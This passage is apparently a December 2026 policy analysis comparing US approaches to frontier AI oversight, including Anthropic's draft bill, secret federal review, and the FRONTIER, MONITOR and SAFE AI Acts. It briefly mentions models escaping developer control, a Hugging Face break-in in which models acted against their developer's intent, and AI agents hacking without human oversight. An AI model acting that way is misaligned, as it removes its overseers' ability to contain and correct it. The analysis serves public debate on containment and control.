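The left-right coalition that wrote to the White House in September asked only for the framework to be published, which is less than either of these. The coalition had more than 25 member organisations, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, according to Stan. A week later, ARI and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked Senate leaders for much more. Their letter, ARI (2026), calls for binding safety standards set by the government,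 compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

#### Anthropic's draft bill

Some developers also want a statutory process. OpenAI said in June that case-by-case access should not become permanent, and Anthropic has drafted a bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that under the bill's main test, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

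Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine developers and their models. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Commerce would then have to ask a judge to block the release, according to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026).

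Under that bill, Lutnick could hardly have taken Fable offline in an afternoon, because he would have had to persuade a judge that a bypass which produced one exploit demonstration threatened a billion-dollar disaster. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He seems to be right, though after June many people would see that as an advantage. Anthropic would benefit directly from the stricter legal test, and as Neely points out, companies that draft their own rules tend to set tests they can pass. The draft would also override some state laws.

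### The defence of discretion

Officials have said little in public to defend the secrecy beyond citing national security and calling the framework unfinished, but there is a reasonable case for keeping the details secret. If the NSA announced that a model counts as covered once it can take over a particular kind of network, foreign intelligence services would learn which attacks worry American officials and where those officials think US defences are weak. A good benchmark may also contain security flaws or hacking methods that the NSA has kept secret, and publishing the questions would reveal them.

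This is a good reason to classify the test and the pass mark, but not the procedure. It is a weaker reason to hide every result, since CAISI and its British counterpart have published detailed hacking scores for Mythos and its rivals.

Defenders of discretion can also point to the speed of change. Eighteen months before December 2026, Trump had not yet published his AI Action Plan, and the Mythos announcement was ten months away. A law written then would probably have focused on the wrong models. However, Congress can fix the procedure in a statute and let an agency revise the technical thresholds, which is how much of American regulation works.

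Their best argument is that cooperation can begin at once. Twenty-four days after Trump signed the June order, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and officials finished the framework within the 60 days he had allowed. No frontier AI bill has moved nearly as fast. Starting voluntarily may also help Congress later. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* says the order builds "the scaffolding that a workable mandatory regime would need", because any such regime needs a benchmark for determining when a model has become dangerous.

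That benefit depends on Congress and outside experts learning how the reviews went, which the secrecy makes difficult. It is also unclear how voluntary the cooperation was. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to government testing in 2024, when nobody was threatening them, so some cooperation would probably have happened without threats. But Just Security observes that companies often join voluntary schemes out of self-interest, and by late June they had an obvious interest in avoiding a letter from Lutnick.

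### Four objections to the present system

#### Smaller developers

A company can't comply with rules it hasn't seen. ARI made this complaint in a post quoted by Nolan: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." No small developer is known to have been penalized under the voluntary framework, though, and the harm so far is mainly commercial. Large companies that have seen the framework can plan their launches around it, while a start-up about to produce its first frontier model has to guess whether officials will want to see the model and how long they will keep it.

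Publication would fix most of this without a statute. A statute could burden small companies more than large ones, because audits and compliance staff cost them proportionally more. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, tried to avoid this by tying most duties to how much a company spends on AI. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said this would let smaller innovators focus on building technology rather than "unnecessary federal red tape".

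#### Favours and punishments

Conner imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, a trusted partner before an election. He also imagines a president holding back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. The James Madison Institute worries that an administration able to block a developer's revenue can demand concessions, which might at first concern safety but later extend to what a model may say.

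There is no public evidence that any of these abuses has happened, but there are warning signs. A federal judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic in their separate contract dispute, although an appeals court rejected that claim in a parallel case. The promises Anthropic made before Commerce lifted its controls all concerned security, but they show how much a company will offer to get a product back on sale.

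However, officials also restricted OpenAI's comparable model, so the evidence better supports the claim that officials could use the present system to punish a company than the claim that they meant to. Outsiders would have trouble telling if an official did so.

A statute would reduce that danger only if it limited what officials can do. Representative Lori Trahan, who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, says AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". But the Commerce Department, which took Fable offline, is a civilian agency. Written reasons and a hearing would have protected Anthropic more than a change of agency.

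#### Staff

In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to companies. Most people who could examine a frontier model work for the developers, who pay far more than a federal agency can. Hatheway also doubts that CAISI is independent of the industry, because it relies on voluntary agreements and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

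CAISI's record is better than one might conclude from these figures. Its quick tests of GPT-5.6 showed that the government can examine one important model at a time if the developer helps. Nobody has shown that the government could examine every frontier model, including those that developers use only internally, or examine any model against its developer's wishes.

This objection is at least as serious for a statute as for discretion, because a law that requires reviews creates a queue if there aren't enough staff to do them. A June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Congress would still have had to provide the money in a separate spending law.

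Outside assessors could help, but they have limited staff too. The Federation of American Scientists' list includes Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and Katie Moussouris had already warned that the university was short of analysts for Gold Eagle.

#### Courts

Anthropic's two disputes with the government show that courts can help when a restriction lasts long enough for a judge to act. In the contract dispute, a judge temporarily blocked part of the government's action about three weeks after the Pentagon's formal designation. The controls on Fable lasted only 18 days, so a court that moved as quickly would have ruled after they ended.

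A request is even harder to challenge. OpenAI received no order that a judge could cancel, and Trump's June order gives companies no rights they can enforce. If a company sued, the government could say its reasons were classified. Judges can read classified evidence in private, but they usually defer to officials on national security. This is the strongest of the four objections, and publishing the framework would not answer it. Answering it would require either a law that gives companies a quick hearing or officials who choose to issue formal decisions.

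### The bills in December 2026

In June, Representatives Trahan, a Democrat, and Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would have imposed federal duties on large developers and, in exchange, blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with three sponsors from each party (LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026)).

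By 4 December, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals. Trahan announced a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released an outline of their SAFE AI Act, followed later by a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The table draws on a comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) and on the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the July FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026). The revised Act may differ in some details from the July version.

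| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Training on more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with extra duties for big spenders | Planned release of an advanced model | Planned use of a frontier model, inside or outside the company |
| **Regulator** | New Commerce official, who licenses private verifiers | New regulator in Commerce, relying on private verifiers | New regulator in Commerce, with government evaluators inside companies |
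| **Power to block** | Temporary orders against an imminent catastrophic risk | No release without approval | Commerce Secretary may block an unacceptably dangerous model |
| **Liability** | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | No special rule reported | Fines, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
| **State laws** | Stronger ones survive; the July version overrode them | Stronger ones survive | Stronger ones survive |

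#### How FRONTIER would have handled Fable

The July FRONTIER Act sorts developers into tiers. Any company that trains a model above the computing threshold must publish a report on it and tell the government about serious safety incidents. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a licensed verifier, who can inspect its records at any time.

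The verifier would judge whether the company has reduced the risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. That is a sensible question, but two honest verifiers could easily disagree without a reliable estimate of the chance of a major attack.

If this version of the bill had been law when Amazon's chief executive called Bessent about Fable, Lutnick could still have acted the next day. The bill lets the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, and skip the usual notice and chance to fix the problem if the danger is too urgent. The whole Fable dispute would have fit within those 45 days, so the time limit alone would not have helped Anthropic.

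Under the procedure, Lutnick would have had to explain the basis of his order and say what would end it. Anthropic could have asked for a fast hearing, where Lutnick would have had to justify the order, and then gone to the federal courts in Washington. Lutnick would also have needed evidence of a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. If the risk came from a user building a cyber weapon, the model would have had to provide help "not otherwise publicly available". Anthropic's claim that cheaper models could do the same tasks would then have been central to the case. On the public evidence, Lutnick would probably have lost, though officials may have had evidence they did not publish.

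The bill has three weaknesses as a law about hacking.

- It makes these emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited a different danger, that foreign military-intelligence services would obtain the models. A future secretary could give the same reason and use export controls again.
- The definition counts property damage, whereas hacking mostly causes theft, lost business and disruption. A long failure of Fedwire, the payment system Bessent worried about, could cost far more than $1 billion without damaging any property. Unless courts read the words broadly, the bill might not cover it.
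- Officials could raise the computing threshold by regulation but the summary mentions no power to lower it, so the law could miss a smaller model that was good at hacking, as Biden's order could.

#### Licensing and government testers

MONITOR goes further by requiring approval for each release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's present approach. They are right about the need for approval, but officials have so far singled out only a few models with strong hacking ability. Licensing every advanced model would be closer to the system, similar to drug approval, that Kevin Hassett described in May and Trump's order disclaimed.

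Licensing could also run into the First Amendment. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that restricting the open release of models, or online access to them, would be an "administrative prior restraint". A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, and courts usually presume that it is unconstitutional. Blocking orders under any of the three bills could face the same problem, but it is greatest where every release needs permission. Congress could improve such a law's chances in court by setting short deadlines and guaranteeing quick judicial review.

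SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, uses them. It is the only one of the three proposals under which the government would do the testing itself, so the government's shortage of staff would affect it most. Because it covers unreleased models, it would also have been the most relevant to the break-in at Hugging Face.

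Its liability rule fits that case too, because the models did something their developer had not intended. The rule seems less suited to a criminal who uses a model to rob a bank, since the model would be doing what its user wanted.

The main drawback is that most of SAFE's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed SAFE in January 2027, the testing system would begin in July 2028. Until then, officials could stop models but would have only the existing voluntary arrangements for deciding when to do so.

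#### Cyber risk and wider dangers

Fear of hacking drove the executive branch's actions, but hacking is only one of the risks Congress is trying to address. FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic risk covers hacking that a model helps someone carry out and hacking that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. It also covers chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and loss of control.

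SAFE is broader still, and would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people in charge of the work. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this to ban fully automated AI research. The provision responds to the fear that AI systems will improve themselves faster than people can control them, and would be unnecessary in a law aimed only at hackers. Still, Rep. Sara Jacobs defended the bill partly by pointing to models that "hack other companies' systems", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

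In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote mostly about developers losing control of AI agents and about threats to humanity, rather than about criminals and foreign hackers. He wanted independent monitors inside AI companies.

Incidents with AI agents have probably done more than Mythos to shape these bills. After the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of FRONTIER's sponsors, pushed in August to add rules on containing models (Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). This matters for the choice of regulator because the NSA's extensive knowledge of hacking is less useful for judging whether a company is automating its research too quickly.

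#### Prospects

None of the three proposals is law, and Congress has been slow even with less controversial ones. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Senate had several competing proposals and no timetable for votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). In the House, Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in some emergencies (Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*).

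State laws may be the hardest part of any deal. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have given developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. By December, all three leading proposals left stronger state laws in place, as ARI and its allies had asked. Trump has wanted a single national standard that overrides state laws since at least December 2025, and he can veto a bill that gives him new duties without one.

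Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three bills. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which should make hearings and votes easier to arrange, but they would need many Republican votes to override a veto.

Meanwhile, the executive branch has kept adding demands. In early December, Trump's Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Such independent checks are a main feature of FRONTIER and MONITOR. Developers may therefore have auditors before Congress has decided who qualifies, what they must examine or who sees the results.
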